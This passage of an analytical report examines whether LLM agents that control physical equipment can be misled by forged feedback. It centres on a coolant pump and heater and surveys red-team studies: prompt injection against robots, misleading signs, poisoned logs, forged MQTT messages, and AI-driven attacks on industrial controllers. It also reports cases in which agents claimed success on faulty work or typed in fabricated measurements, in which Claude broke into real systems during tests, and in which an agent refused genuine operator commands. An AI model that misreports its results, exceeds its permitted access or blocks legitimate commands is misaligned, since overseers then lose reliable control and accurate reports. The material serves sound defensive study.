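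Two other attacks targeted the sensor's surroundings and required no login. *WALNUT* (Trippel, Weisse and colleagues, 2017) used sound to make accelerometers, which are small motion sensors, report movements that had not happened. *Trick or Heat?* (Tu, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2019) used electromagnetic interference to shift the readings of temperature sensors, including those in infant incubators.

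### How reachable is the access?

Stuxnet required detailed knowledge of one plant and its equipment, and for years the need for such expertise gave plants some protection. Tests published by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton on 6 October 2026 suggest that AI models can now supply some of that expertise. The models in these tests were the attackers rather than the targets of deception, so the results concern how an attacker might reach the feedback channel.

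InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) describes an isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, that imitated a factory. It had office, intermediate and production networks, industrial controllers, operator screens, a motor and a robot arm. The AI models received the network boundaries and general directions, but no source code or technical documents. They achieved the objective in all eight scenarios. In one, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control network in a little over 16 minutes.

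The test of the SCADA system, the software operators use to monitor and command a plant, is the most relevant to false feedback. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* reports that a model first edited the wrong version of the operator interface and saw that nothing had changed. The model then found the version in use and took over the control room's whole screen. It also discovered a gateway with open, authenticated connections to 14 devices, including every programmable controller it had identified. It noted that it could send commands to those controllers and "make the operator screens lie".

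The model did not carry out that last idea. *The Factory Is Still Running*, in Eurasia Review, points out that the model only inferred the capability and that no operator was fooled by false measurements. Taking over a whole screen is also easy to notice. Showing a believable flow of 2.3 litres a minute while the real flow falls is a different task, probably easy for a single number and harder for a plant with hundreds of related readings.

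The models mostly used ordinary methods, namely default passwords and the devices' own communication protocols. InfoCom notes that many industrial systems lack authentication or encryption. On such a system, a false message can look exactly like a real one because the protocol doesn't verify who sent it. In another test, a model noticed that a protective relay, which cuts the power when it detects an electrical fault, was sending the same request every second and getting no answer. The model worked out how to impersonate the partner the relay was trying to reach.

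Firewalls, separation between networks and security software on individual computers delayed or stopped some actions. One controller initially rejected a stop command, and a local setting prevented a remote motor start in one run. The models often found another route, but a similar setting on the coolant installation's heater could block a network command regardless of the agent's conclusion about the flow.

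These results warrant caution. Booz Allen, which sells cybersecurity services, chose the objectives and built the environment. It used two models from leading companies, according to InfoCom, which cites The Register, but did not name them, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the work. People approved every exploit and every action that could have a physical effect. Booz Allen calls the findings preliminary. Success in eight chosen scenarios also does not establish a success rate for real plants, which differ in layout and mechanical safeguards.

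Limited evidence from elsewhere supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to speed up emulated attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. According to Help Net Security, the industrial security company Dragos reported in May 2026 on a real intrusion into Mexican government networks. The attacker used commercial AI, mostly Claude, and singled out a water-management interface, but Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

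For someone building the coolant installation, the 14-device gateway is probably the most useful detail in the Booz Allen tests. Connecting the pump, flow sensor and heater through one gateway is convenient and cheap, but an attacker who controls the gateway can stop the pump and send a false flow reading that hides the stoppage.

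## What have experiments with false inputs shown?

Researchers have given false input to LLM agents that control simulated robots, drones, computer systems and household devices, and the agents often acted on it. However, many of these inputs were injected instructions, which an agent can follow without being wrong about the state of the equipment. The most relevant results for the coolant installation come from tests in which the agent received false data and a prerequisite for its action was not met.

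### False labels and range readings in RIPA

Nima Dorzhiev of Pennsylvania State University ran the experiments in *RIPA* on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. The robot reads the text on an object through a camera and passes it to a language model, whose output determines whether the robot drives to zone A or zone B. In the largest test, the attacker could change the label on an object but had no access to the robot's software. Each altered label mentioned zone A, followed by an instruction to go to zone B. The instruction was an explicit command to ignore the task, a line that imitated a system message, or text that imitated a prompt template, the fixed format that separates the parts of a model's input.

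The table shows how often the robot drove to zone B in 100 runs of each combination. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size.

| Model | Parameters | Open command | Imitation system message | Imitation template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 284 billion | 99% | 93% | 61% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-Turbo | 70 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
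| Llama-3-8B-Instruct-Lite | 8 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct-Turbo | 7 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | about 4 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The attack's average success rate was 83.5%. Model size didn't reliably predict resistance, since the smallest model did as badly as the one with 70 billion parameters. The five models also differ in training and hosting, so the results don't show what made some of them more resistant. DeepSeek's 61% is probably a little low, because no movement command arrived within eight seconds in 15% of its runs, and Dorzhiev counted these as failures of the attack. Among the remaining runs, the rate was about 72%.

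Dorzhiev also converted the texts into speech and gave DeepSeek a speech recogniser's transcripts, with 30 runs each. The imitation template's word error rate was 92%, but the robot still drove to zone B in 29 of 30 runs. Noise in a channel evidently gives little protection if the model can still guess the meaning.

All of these inputs were injected instructions, and they sent the robot to the wrong destination. Nothing in the set-up made zone B unsafe, so the robot violated no prerequisite.

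The range-sensor test did use false data. The attacker needed to be able to publish messages on the robot's internal network, which by default does not check who sends them. Dorzhiev tested only DeepSeek, with 30 runs for each of three false patterns, and the attack succeeded in all 90 runs. A false obstacle straight ahead made the robot turn left. The robot stopped when the false readings showed obstacles in all eight directions, and also when they showed obstacles everywhere except straight ahead.

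This perfect score is less informative than it looks. A robot should stop if its sensor reports obstacles on every side, so the test mainly measured whether the model acts on its sensor readings, as it should. *RIPA* calls the result expected, because the controller does not check the readings against other sensors or earlier readings. The model also ran at a temperature of zero, which removes most of the random variation from its answers, so thirty runs with the same input provide little more evidence than one.

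The robot also erred on the side of caution, turning or stopping when it could have continued, and again it violated no prerequisite. The equivalent of a forged coolant flow would be a report of open space in front of a real obstacle. Dorzhiev didn't test that, but in the control runs the model drove forward when the readings showed 3.5 metres free in every direction. If a false reading had hidden an obstacle, the model would have received the same text, so it would presumably have driven into the obstacle.

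An attacker with this access could also send movement commands directly, but false readings are harder to notice because the logs show a robot responding sensibly to obstacles. A monitor that compares the robot's movements with the model's decisions also finds no mismatch.

Dorzhiev tested one defence, a filter that checks labels and speech for suspicious wording and sends some doubtful cases to a second language model. It blocked all the original attacks and none of the 20 harmless commands. In 570 trials with 19 disguised versions of those attacks, 58 (10.2%) got through, all from two of the versions. The filter does not check range readings, which reach the model by another route. The robot's software framework, ROS 2, has an authentication option that would stop an unauthorised program from publishing readings, but it would not stop someone from spoofing the sensor.

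### Signs that assert a false condition

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed misleading signs in front of vehicles controlled by models that interpret images and text. They assumed an attacker who knows the general scene and the model's instructions and can place a sign in the camera's view, but cannot touch the vehicle or break into its software. They used a language model to help find effective wording, then adjusted the sign's appearance, mainly its colours. They tested GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model that anyone can download.

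A simulated drone had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one for an emergency landing. DriveLM, a driving system, had to choose an action from camera images of real streets. CloudTrack, a tracking system for drones, had to find a particular police car. In a physical test, another vehicle blocked the path of a small robotic vehicle. The table shows how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The first three rows use images that were not used to design the signs.

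| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| DriveLM | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| CloudTrack | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Robotic vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic vehicle, sign beside the path | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

On the images used to design the signs, GPT-4o's rates were 72.75% for the landing and 81.78% for DriveLM. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* gives 68.1% for the landing, which differs from the current version of the paper. InternVL gave the attacker's answer in a third of DriveLM trials without a sign, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points.

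Some of the signs contain no command, although Burbano and colleagues describe them all as hijacking commands. The signs for the robotic vehicle were instructions to proceed. The CloudTrack sign was false data, because it put the name of a police force on a civilian car. A sign reading "Safe to land" makes a false statement about the condition of a roof, and it is the closest match in these experiments to a forged flow reading.

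The team tested that sign in a closed-loop simulation, in which the drone receives new images as it moves. The drone had two roofs to choose from, one clear and one with debris. Without a sign, it always landed on the clear roof. With "Safe to land" on the roof with debris, it went to that roof in 92% of runs. A clear surface is a prerequisite for landing, so this was out-of-order execution, although only in simulation and with a single condition rather than a sequence of steps.

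The model explained that it chose the left roof because of the clear indication that landing there was safe, and passed over the right roof, which looked empty, because it had no such indication. An agent makes a similar mistake if it trusts an "OK" from the pump over a flow reading. In the robotic vehicle test, GPT-4o mentioned the risk of a collision but then took the sign's instruction to proceed as evidence that moving forward was safe. The path was blocked, so the condition for following the instruction was not met either. The test used photographs from the vehicle's camera, taken in different light and with the obstacle in different positions.

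In both tests, the camera still showed the danger. Replacing a flow reading removes the true evidence, which should make the deception easier. However, these percentages are for signs that the team had optimised. On the landing task, signs with well-chosen words in plain colours misled GPT-4o in 25.5% of trials, while signs with poorly chosen words in optimised colours misled it in only 6.3%. A forged flow reading probably needs much less refinement, because the agent is already set up to receive a number from the sensor and has a rule for using it.

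Burbano and colleagues did not test any defences. They propose filters and further training, but point out that a vehicle that ignored all text would miss legitimate signs, such as those workers use to direct traffic.

### Interception between a robot and its model

*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* explains that a model uses the report after each action to verify success, detect failures and correct its plan. If an attacker alters that report on its way to a remote model, the model checks its work against false evidence.

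The survey focuses on the model's reasoning and planning and excludes attacks on low-level perception and motor control. It sorts attacks into jailbreaking, which bypasses a model's safety training; backdoors, which are hidden behaviours activated by a trigger; and prompt injection. These categories mostly concern control over the model's decisions. They are a poor guide to how often an agent would accept an altered reading, which depends heavily on whether the connection is encrypted and authenticated.

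The survey also notes that a robot may behave differently when someone rewords a command without changing its meaning. An interception experiment would therefore need control runs with unaltered traffic, like the trials without signs in *CHAI*, to separate the attack's effect from ordinary variation.

### Poisoned telemetry

Telemetry is the logs, measurements and request records that computer systems produce about their own operation. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls it an observation channel that an adversary can write to. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, used this channel to mislead agents that diagnose and repair faults in IT systems.

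The attacker could only send requests to a public website or similar interface. Malformed requests cause errors, and the system often copies part of the request into its error log. The attacker filled that part with a false explanation of the errors and a matching repair. In the main tests, more than 100 errors within a minute triggered an alert. The agent then investigated and read the logs, including the attacker's explanation.

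Pasquini and colleagues tested two agent designs and two models on three applications (a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking site). The attacker tried to get the agents to make one of three harmful repairs: adding a malicious source of software, going back to a version with known security holes, or weakening a security setting. The team ran each of the 36 combinations five times, and the agents adopted the attacker's repair in 90% of the 180 trials. The rate was 96% for GPT-4o and 84% for GPT-4.1. Another language model judged whether the agent's repair matched the attacker's, and the team found no errors in the 20 judgements they checked by hand.

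The input combined false data with a suggestion, and the false diagnosis was essential to the attack. The team replaced it with ten standard forms of injected instruction that demanded the same kind of repair, and ran each three times on the combination that had been easiest to attack, but none succeeded. The agent identified the text as malicious in 53.6% of runs and ignored it in 42.9%. The original attack also consistently evaded three detectors of injected instructions, which supports the earlier argument that such filters miss false data.

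The agents sometimes made the false diagnosis more convincing. One agent looked up the web server's exact version, which the attacker had not supplied, and included it in its explanation. A human reviewer would see a wrong conclusion supported by correct details. An agent controlling coolant might likewise report a forged flow reading alongside the pump's real speed.

GPT-4.1 seems to have done better because it more often noticed that the log entries looked broken and contained advice that didn't belong there. That advantage may not carry over to the coolant installation, where a forged flow reading would look normal.

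Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence. Before the agent starts work, a program sends a unique marker through the system's public entry points and finds every place in the telemetry where the marker appears. It then creates templates that replace the text in those places with neutral labels, such as a numbered user name. None of the attacks succeeded when the team repeated them with this defence.

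The defence works because an agent can usually diagnose a fault without text from outsiders. But the agent does need the flow reading, and it cannot confirm the flow if a label has replaced the number. The defence also assumes that the attacker can only send ordinary requests. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that it would not stop someone who installs a malicious tool.

These agents chose wrong repairs in tests with no physical equipment and no required order of steps. The experiment didn't measure whether an agent would check that a fault exists before trying to repair it, though the fault's existence could be considered a prerequisite for the repair.

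### Forged commands and late reports

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*, studied a home network on which three agents controlled lights, switches and other devices through MQTT. Many household and industrial devices use this protocol to exchange messages through a broker. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, which are newer than the models in the sign and telemetry tests.

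The broker accepted commands that had no sender, had a false sender, were replayed, or were published directly to a safety-critical topic. The test measured whether the broker would accept these commands, not how often an agent would obey them, and it gives no success rate for false feedback. Still, a broker that does not verify who sent a command is unlikely to verify the source of a flow reading either.

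The study's timing measurements are more informative about delayed feedback. Over 150 trials, the device's new state was confirmed an average of 117 milliseconds after the command started, and in less than 152 milliseconds in 95% of trials. That is fast enough for a light, but in the coolant installation, such an early confirmation could cover only the pump's switch or motor, not the flow.

Zhan and colleagues then disconnected a phone running one of the agents from Wi-Fi. Restoring contact over USB took 35.7 seconds. USB is an unusual backup route, and they regard the figure as an upper limit for typical systems. During such a gap, an agent could keep relying on a flow reading more than half a minute old. Even without an outage or an attack, the agents' separate copies of shared information diverged within minutes. An agent controlling the heater could similarly have an outdated copy of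 the pump's status.

After the forged-message tests, the coordinating agent started to treat all MQTT traffic as suspect and refused genuine commands from its operator, which a person had to confirm through a separate messaging app. This was a single incident, but it shows that suspicion also carries risks. An agent that distrusts a report of coolant flow will safely leave the heater off, but if it also distrusts an order to switch the heater off, the heater may overheat.

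In *Models, Agents and Prompt Injections*, the blogger veganmosfet hid instructions in a web page and got six models, including GPT-5, to switch on a pump in a mock industrial control system. The post gives one demonstration for each model. It did not test forged readings, but one ordinary listing showed the pump as off and its flow as 12.4, and a model with 4 billion parameters repeated both values without comment. The model did nothing wrong, since the user had only asked for a list, but an agent that has to confirm a flow would need to notice the contradiction.

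### How much of this concerns out-of-order execution?

The percentages in the table cannot be compared, because each experiment defines success differently. A broker accepting a forged command, for example, is a much weaker result than a drone being diverted to an unsafe roof.

| Experiment | False input | Trials | Result | Defence tested | Prerequisite violated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RIPA*, labels | Instruction | 1,500 | 83.5% drove to the wrong zone | Filter; 10.2% of disguised attacks got through | No |
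| *RIPA*, range readings | False data | 90 | 100% turned or stopped needlessly | None | No |
| *CHAI*, "Safe to land" | False data | Repeated simulated flights | 92% went to the unsafe roof | None | Yes, in simulation |
| *CHAI*, robotic vehicle | Instruction | Photographs from the vehicle | GPT-4o chose to proceed in 87.8% or 92.5%, depending on the sign's position | None | Yes, the path was blocked |
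| Pasquini and colleagues | False diagnosis with a suggested repair | 180 | 90% adopted the harmful repair | Removal of outsiders' text; no attack succeeded | Not tested |
| Zhan and colleagues | Forged and replayed commands | Four kinds of message | Broker accepted all four | None | Not tested |
| veganmosfet | Instruction | One demonstration per model | All six models switched on the pump | None | Not tested |

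Very little of this evidence bears directly on whether agents execute steps out of order. Only the two CHAI tests show a model choosing an action whose prerequisite was not met, and only the "Safe to land" test used a false statement about the physical state to cause this. None of these experiments gave an agent two steps in a fixed order, forged a report that the first was complete, and measured how often the agent went on to the second.

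The indirect evidence is stronger. It suggests that an agent would probably switch on the heater if its only evidence were a forged reading of 2.3 litres a minute. It is much harder to predict how often an agent would notice a forgery that other evidence contradicted. The tests that measured success rates mostly used older or smaller models than the Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra agents in RUIBench, and newer models may be better at spotting contradictions.

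## Can the agent detect false feedback by itself?

An agent can detect some false feedback by itself. If the coolant installation reports a flow of 2.3 litres a minute but also reports that the pump is off, the agent can notice the conflict. It can also notice physically implausible readings, such as full flow a fifth of a second after the pump starts when the pipe takes eight seconds to fill. Finally, it can request another reading, such as the heater's temperature, and stop if the readings conflict.

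A language model has an advantage over a fixed program here, because it has learned a lot about pumps and heaters and may notice an inconsistency that nobody wrote a check for. In *I gave Claude a laser*, an experimental physicist connected Claude to a laser diode, a power supply and an optical power meter, and found its understanding of physics surprisingly good. This is one person's judgement of a simple set-up, but more systematic evidence also exists.

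### Agents that checked their work

In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) let agents operate a microscope that moves a fine metal tip over a surface and builds an image from the electric current between tip and surface. The agents had to reshape a damaged tip until the images showed the sample's regular pattern of atoms. After each action that changed something, the harness took the measurements that a human operator had linked to that action and returned them with the result.

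In one 71-minute run, the agent received no human messages after the start. When a partial scan showed a bump rising towards the tip, the agent stopped the scan and withdrew the tip. It moved further away when an area it expected to be clean contained debris. In another run, an agent applied the same 5-volt pulse twice. The first pulse made the tip worse and the second sharpened it, but the difference was visible only in the images taken afterwards.

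Measurements help less if the agent can declare a task complete before looking at them. *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) tested four models on writing code for mechanical parts, such as a flange with a ring of bolt holes. Each model attempted 13 tasks three times under each set of rules. Software measured every finished part and compared it with the specification. Any measurements the agent received came without a verdict, so it had to compare them with the specification itself.

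| Rule | Correct parts | Wrong parts that looked sound and that the agent declared done | Completion claims that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no measurements | 64.1% | 22 of 156 | 64.1% |
| Measurements available, but the agent could claim completion without seeing those of its final version | 64.1% | 14 of 156 | 67.6% |
| No claim accepted until the agent had seen measurements of its final version | 77.6% | 5 of 156 | 96.0% |
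| A separate checker, running the same model, decided | 61.5% | 4 of 156 | 95.5% |

Making measurements available did not raise the success rate. The rate rose when the harness rejected completion claims until the agent had seen the measurements. Wrong parts fell from 14 to 5, but this could be chance (p = 0.056), and for two of the models, the runs without this requirement took place three months after the runs with it. The evidence that the requirement made the agents' claims more accurate is much stronger.

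This study gave agents only true measurements, so it tested whether they use accurate feedback rather than whether they can recognise false feedback. Some agents failed to use even accurate feedback. One made a part with a hole 15 millimetres deep instead of 30, received the correct measurement, mentioned in its final reply that the hole was half the required depth, and still declared the part done.

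In *LoopHIL*, Shah, Sara and colleagues (2026) tested agents on real radio equipment. Six models attempted four tasks, from transmitting a plain signal to programming a small tag that sends data by reflecting another transmitter's signal. Each model tried each task once with ordinary coding tools and once through LoopHIL, a harness with typed tools, which accept only defined kinds of input. Its instruments report features such as a frequency or an error rate instead of long lists of raw samples.

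LoopHIL also has a "verification ladder", a fixed series of tests that takes its own measurements, stops at the first failure, and reports which device and which part of the system seem to be at fault. The order of the tests matters. For example, the ladder measures the tag's signal relative to the main transmitter's, so that an error in the transmitter doesn't look like a fault in the tag. The agent has to set its specification before the tests begin and cannot loosen it later.

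Completed runs rose from 13 of 24 (54%) to 19 of 24 (79%), and from one of six to five of six on the hardest task. With one run per combination, the exact size of the gain is uncertain. Much of the gain also came from outside the model, because the ladder did some of the checking and ready-made tools did some of the configuration. The results are therefore stronger evidence for giving an agent better checks than for trusting its judgement.

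Shah and colleagues also counted unsupported claims, in which the agent reported passing results that an independent hardware check did not confirm. These fell from seven to four, all from the two smallest models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Some of these agents typed in the expected result or generated the "measurement" in software. Asking an agent that has forged its own feedback in this way to check the reading again is unlikely to help.

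### Noticing a fault without finding its cause

The microscope agents did less well with faults they had not met before. The microscope's coarse walker, a motor that carries the tip to a new area in tiny steps, jammed during the experiments. The agent detected a problem but guessed that the tip had walked off the crystal onto the glue around it, so it ordered larger movements. It later concluded, correctly, that the number of steps it had commanded did not measure how far the tip had moved, but it never identified the jam.

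The operator then told the agent about the jam and raised the motor's voltage. The agent ordered another 6,000 steps, and the images indicate that the tip moved only about 6.5 nanometres. The agent eventually finished the task. If someone closed a valve in the coolant installation, an agent there could make a similar mistake by blaming the low flow on a slow pump and increasing the pump's speed.

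Knowing about the jam from the start helped only one of two models. Claude Opus 5 moved the tip 200 to 500 steps at a time, checked each move and completed the task. GPT-5.4 mini received the same prompt but ordered moves of up to 3,000 steps and failed. With one run per model, this is weak evidence that a more capable model makes better use of a diagnosis.

In another test, the operator bent a tip before loading it and didn't tell the agent. The agent first claimed to see the atomic pattern, but the operator rejected this. It then noticed spikes in the current over areas that looked smooth, suggested that the tip had a second point, tried all its procedures and stopped. A human operator who took over could not restore full resolution either, and Cheng and colleagues caution that the available observations may not have been enough to identify the bend. Stopping was still useful, and an agent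 can do it without knowing the cause of a problem, for example by leaving a heater off when the coolant readings look strange.

A wrong diagnosis is more dangerous when the agent acts on it. noze describes a test at the drug company Genentech in which Claude controlled a machine that moves liquids between the wells of a plate. Bubbles in one well caused an error. Claude retried in the same well with different settings, and the retries stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. According to Anthropic, the researchers had to guide Claude to see that the errors were physical failures, not software bugs. After they told it to move to a clean well and mix less, it followed this advice for the rest of the run.

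Similarly, in LoopHIL, an agent working without the harness saw that the tag's processor was not running and blamed the wiring. The feedback was genuine in all of these cases. An attacker could make diagnosis harder by choosing a false report that supports the explanation the agent already prefers.

Claude models broke into real computer systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests in 2026. Anthropic's assessment found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. Separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise that the system was real when they received the tool outputs from that model's incident without the earlier context. Similarly, the fresh judge in RUIBench recognised failures that the original agent had missed.

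### Why ten readings are little better than one

Even an agent that reasons perfectly cannot remove some doubts by rereading the same sensor. Suppose the agent initially assigns a probability of 0.9 to coolant flowing. A genuine sensor is wrong 1% of the time, whether or not coolant is flowing. There is also a 5% chance that someone has forged the channel so that it always reports "flowing". For simplicity, assume that forgery is equally likely whether or not coolant is flowing, and that a genuine sensor's errors are independent across readings.

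The table lists the four possible situations and the probability of each before any reading. It also shows that probability multiplied by the chance that the situation would produce one "flowing" report, or ten in a row.

| Situation | Before any reading | With one "flowing" report | With ten "flowing" reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine channel, coolant flowing | 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 | 0.855 × 0.99 = 0.84645 | 0.855 × 0.99¹⁰ = 0.77325 |
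| Genuine channel, no flow | 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 | 0.095 × 0.01 = 0.00095 | 0.095 × 0.01¹⁰, almost 0 |
| Forged channel, coolant flowing | 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 | 0.045 × 1 = 0.045 | 0.045 × 1 = 0.045 |
| Forged channel, no flow | 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 | 0.005 × 1 = 0.005 | 0.005 × 1 = 0.005 |
| Total | 1 | 0.8974 | 0.82325 |

To find the remaining doubt, the agent adds the two "no flow" entries in a column and divides by that column's total:

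- After one report, the doubt is (0.00095 + 0.005) ÷ 0.8974 = 0.0066, or 0.66%.
- After ten reports, it is 0.005 ÷ 0.82325 = 0.0061, or 0.61%.

The first report reduces the probability that no coolant is flowing from 10% to 0.66%, but the next nine barely reduce it further. Repeated reports can rule out random errors by a genuine sensor, but these errors account for only 0.00095 of the 0.00595 joint probability that no coolant is flowing and the first report is "flowing". The other 0.005 comes from a forged channel, which reports "flowing" every time, so more reports don't reduce it. If forgery were impossible, the probability of no flow would be 0.11% after one report and about 0.001% after two.

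A very long run of identical reports eventually increases the agent's doubt about the flow. This doubt is lowest after two reports, at 0.56%, and reaches about 1.4% after a hundred. A genuine sensor with a 1% error rate should have reported "no flow" at least once by then, so an unbroken record becomes evidence of forgery. After thousands of reports, the agent should be almost certain that the channel is forged. Its doubt about the flow would then return to near its starting value of 10%, because a forged channel gives no information about the coolant.

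The calculation probably understates how much doubt should remain. Someone who forges a flow reading may well have closed the valve too. If a forged channel always meant no flow, the doubt would be about 5.7% after one report and 6.1% after ten. Real sensor errors also tend to repeat, because a stuck sensor gives the same wrong value each time, so repeated reports may not remove even the doubt due to sensor error.

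The agent can do better by changing something and watching the response. Before heating, it could stop the pump and read the flow again. A genuine sensor would nearly always report "no flow", while this forgery would still report "flowing". But a better forgery, such as the malware that Garcia and colleagues built, would imitate the correct response.

### What suspicion costs

An agent could respond to this doubt by refusing to continue until a person has checked the equipment. Claude often did so in a test at QuEra Computing, which builds quantum computers from individual atoms. It had to restore a laser to its exact frequency after a disturbance, and spent nights running experiments without supervision. According to noze, it often stopped to wait for confirmation before actions it judged even slightly risky, so some experiments stayed paused all night. QuEra's team still preferred this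 to an agent that was not cautious enough.

Whether that preference is right for the coolant installation depends on how much harm a dry start would do compared with a delay. If there is a 0.66% chance that coolant isn't flowing, and a person's check would remove all doubt, waiting is worthwhile when running the heater dry would do more than about 150 times as much harm as the delay. A laboratory fire would easily exceed that, but the loss of a cheap heating element might not. Over 1,000 runs with a "flowing" report, an agent that always waited would prevent about seven dry starts and delay 993 safe ones. The person approving the runs might also stop checking carefully.

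A suspicious model can also reject what is correct. In the mechanical design study, the separate checker withheld approval from 11 correct parts and only three incorrect ones that looked sound. Adding the checker did not improve the success rate, partly because many attempts with it never produced a valid part. For the coolant pump, rejecting genuine feedback would usually delay heating unnecessarily, but it could be dangerous once the heater is on.

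An agent's stated confidence does not reliably show when a person should step in. Rodrigues and colleagues found that agents that had to look at measurements before claiming success generally gave more informative confidence scores, but Qwen3.7-max remained completely confident whether its parts were right or wrong. Even a well-calibrated score depends on the evidence behind it. In the example above, an agent that has not considered forgery would report 0.11% doubt after one reading, about a sixth of the correct figure.

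### What could a more capable model catch?

A more capable model could improve on today's agents wherever the evidence of a problem has already reached it.

| Report | Evidence that could expose the problem | Could a more capable model catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Flow of 2.3 litres a minute while the pump is off | The pump's status | Yes |
| Full flow a fifth of a second after the pump starts | The time the pipe takes to fill | Yes, if it knows the filling time and when the sensor took the reading |
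| Normal flow while the heater warms much faster than usual | The heater's temperature | Yes, but only after heating has begun |
| Genuine flow from a sensor placed before a fork in the pipe | A plan of the pipes | Yes, if it has the plan |
| Forged flow of 2.3 litres a minute at the expected time, with no other measurement | None that reaches the agent | No |
| Forged pump status, flow and temperature that all agree and respond normally | None that reaches the agent | No |

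No model could detect the false feedback in the last two cases. By Bayes' rule, receiving a set of reports multiplies the odds that coolant is flowing by the probability of those reports if it is flowing, divided by their probability if it is not. If the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and the reports don't change the odds. Cheng and colleagues make the same point about their microscope, where an agent cannot distinguish physical states that produce the same readings.

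People have this limit too. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) describes how an experienced specialist tuned a laser by hand and left an unwanted vibration near 220 kilohertz in its control system. The instruments people normally watch while tuning did not show it, but a separate instrument did.

A more capable model could still detect that its evidence is inadequate and request a different kind. For example, it might take into account that the pump and the flow sensor share a gateway with a default password, and assign forgery a probability above 5%. The higher probability would be a good reason to leave the heater off, but it would not show whether coolant was flowing.

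Even without an attacker, QuEra's laser can settle at the wrong frequency after a disturbance and still appear to have recovered. The control program that Claude wrote therefore reports success only when the usual signal looks right and a separate wavelength measurement matches the target. In 700 trials, it restored the laser 695 times and correctly did not report success in the other five. The coolant installation needs a comparable second measurement that someone able to forge the flow reading cannot also change.

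## What makes a second measurement independent?

Two measurements of the coolant flow are independent if, whatever the true flow, an error in one does not change the probability of an error in the other. Their readings normally still agree, because both measure the same flow. If x is the true flow and y₁ and y₂ are the readings, independence means that P(y₁, y₂ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x).

People building a small installation cannot measure those probabilities, but they can trace both channels from the pipe to the agent and list every part the channels share. A single fault or attacker at a shared part can corrupt both readings. The agent must also be unable to change the measurement, so a second sensor cannot serve as a check on the agent if the agent can edit the file that stores the sensor's readings.

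### What two channels can share

| Shared part | A fault that corrupts both readings | An attack that corrupts both readings |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor type | Air bubbles disturb two flow meters of the same design in the same way | Interference at one frequency shifts both meters |
| Position | Both meters sit before a fork, so neither measures the heater's share | Someone opens the other branch and leaves the meters alone |
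| Power supply | A sagging voltage makes both signals drift | Someone lowers the voltage on purpose |
| Network or gateway | The gateway freezes and keeps sending its last values | An intruder rewrites both values as they pass |
| Driver | One wrong unit conversion scales both flows | An altered driver returns 2.3 for every meter |
| Credentials | A maintenance script with access to both meters resets both calibrations | One stolen password opens both meters |
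| Interpreting model | The model makes the same wrong inference from both readings | A misleading note in the model's input changes how it reads both |

Some shared parts are hard to see. Two flow meters from different brands may contain the same sensing element, and two network cables may end at the same switch. Readings that all pass through one gateway, like the one in the Booz Allen tests, are not independent of each other.

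The interpreting model is the least familiar entry in the table. RUIBench showed with its judge that a fresh context removes some of the dependence even when the model stays the same. But that judge looked at the same images as the agent, so an attacker who forged those images would have deceived both. When the check only compares a number with a limit, it is simpler to leave the model out. A few lines of ordinary code can test whether 2.3 is at least 2, and a note in a prompt can't affect that code.

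### Four measurements on the pump

The coolant installation offers at least four kinds of evidence that the pump is doing its job.

| Measurement | What it responds to | How it can look normal without flow at the heater |
|---|---|---|
| Status flag | The pump controller's record of its own state | A valve is closed, the reservoir is empty or the coupling is broken |
| Motor current | The mechanical load on the motor | The coolant is going round another loop |
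| Flow meter | Coolant passing one point in the pipe | The meter sits before a fork, or has stuck |
| Temperature difference across the cooling jacket | Heat that the coolant carries away | The heater is off, or still coolant never reaches the outlet sensor |

The status flag adds very little to the other measurements. If the motor current reading also comes from the pump's controller, the two count as one channel, because anyone who controls the controller can forge both. A clamp around the supply cable, with a separate meter and connection, measures the same current without involving the pump's electronics. This current is useful because most small pumps draw noticeably less when they run dry or lose their coupling. Its response to a closed valve depends on the pump's design, so someone has to close the valve once and record what happens.

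The temperature difference is the most independent of the four measurements because it relies on heat rather than movement. If the coolant is water, a 1-kilowatt heater warms it by about 7 °C as it passes through the jacket at 2 litres a minute, and by about 14 °C at 1 litre a minute. But there is no difference to measure until the heater is on, so this reading cannot confirm coolant flow beforehand. Worse, if the coolant stops completely, the heat stays in the jacket, and an outlet sensor a little way down the pipe may show almost no rise, which an agent could mistake for excellent flow. A sensor on the heater's surface would distinguish the two cases.

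Before heating, the flow meter and the clamp are the useful pair to compare. Once the heater is on, the temperatures provide a third check with a different physical basis.

### What a second channel is worth

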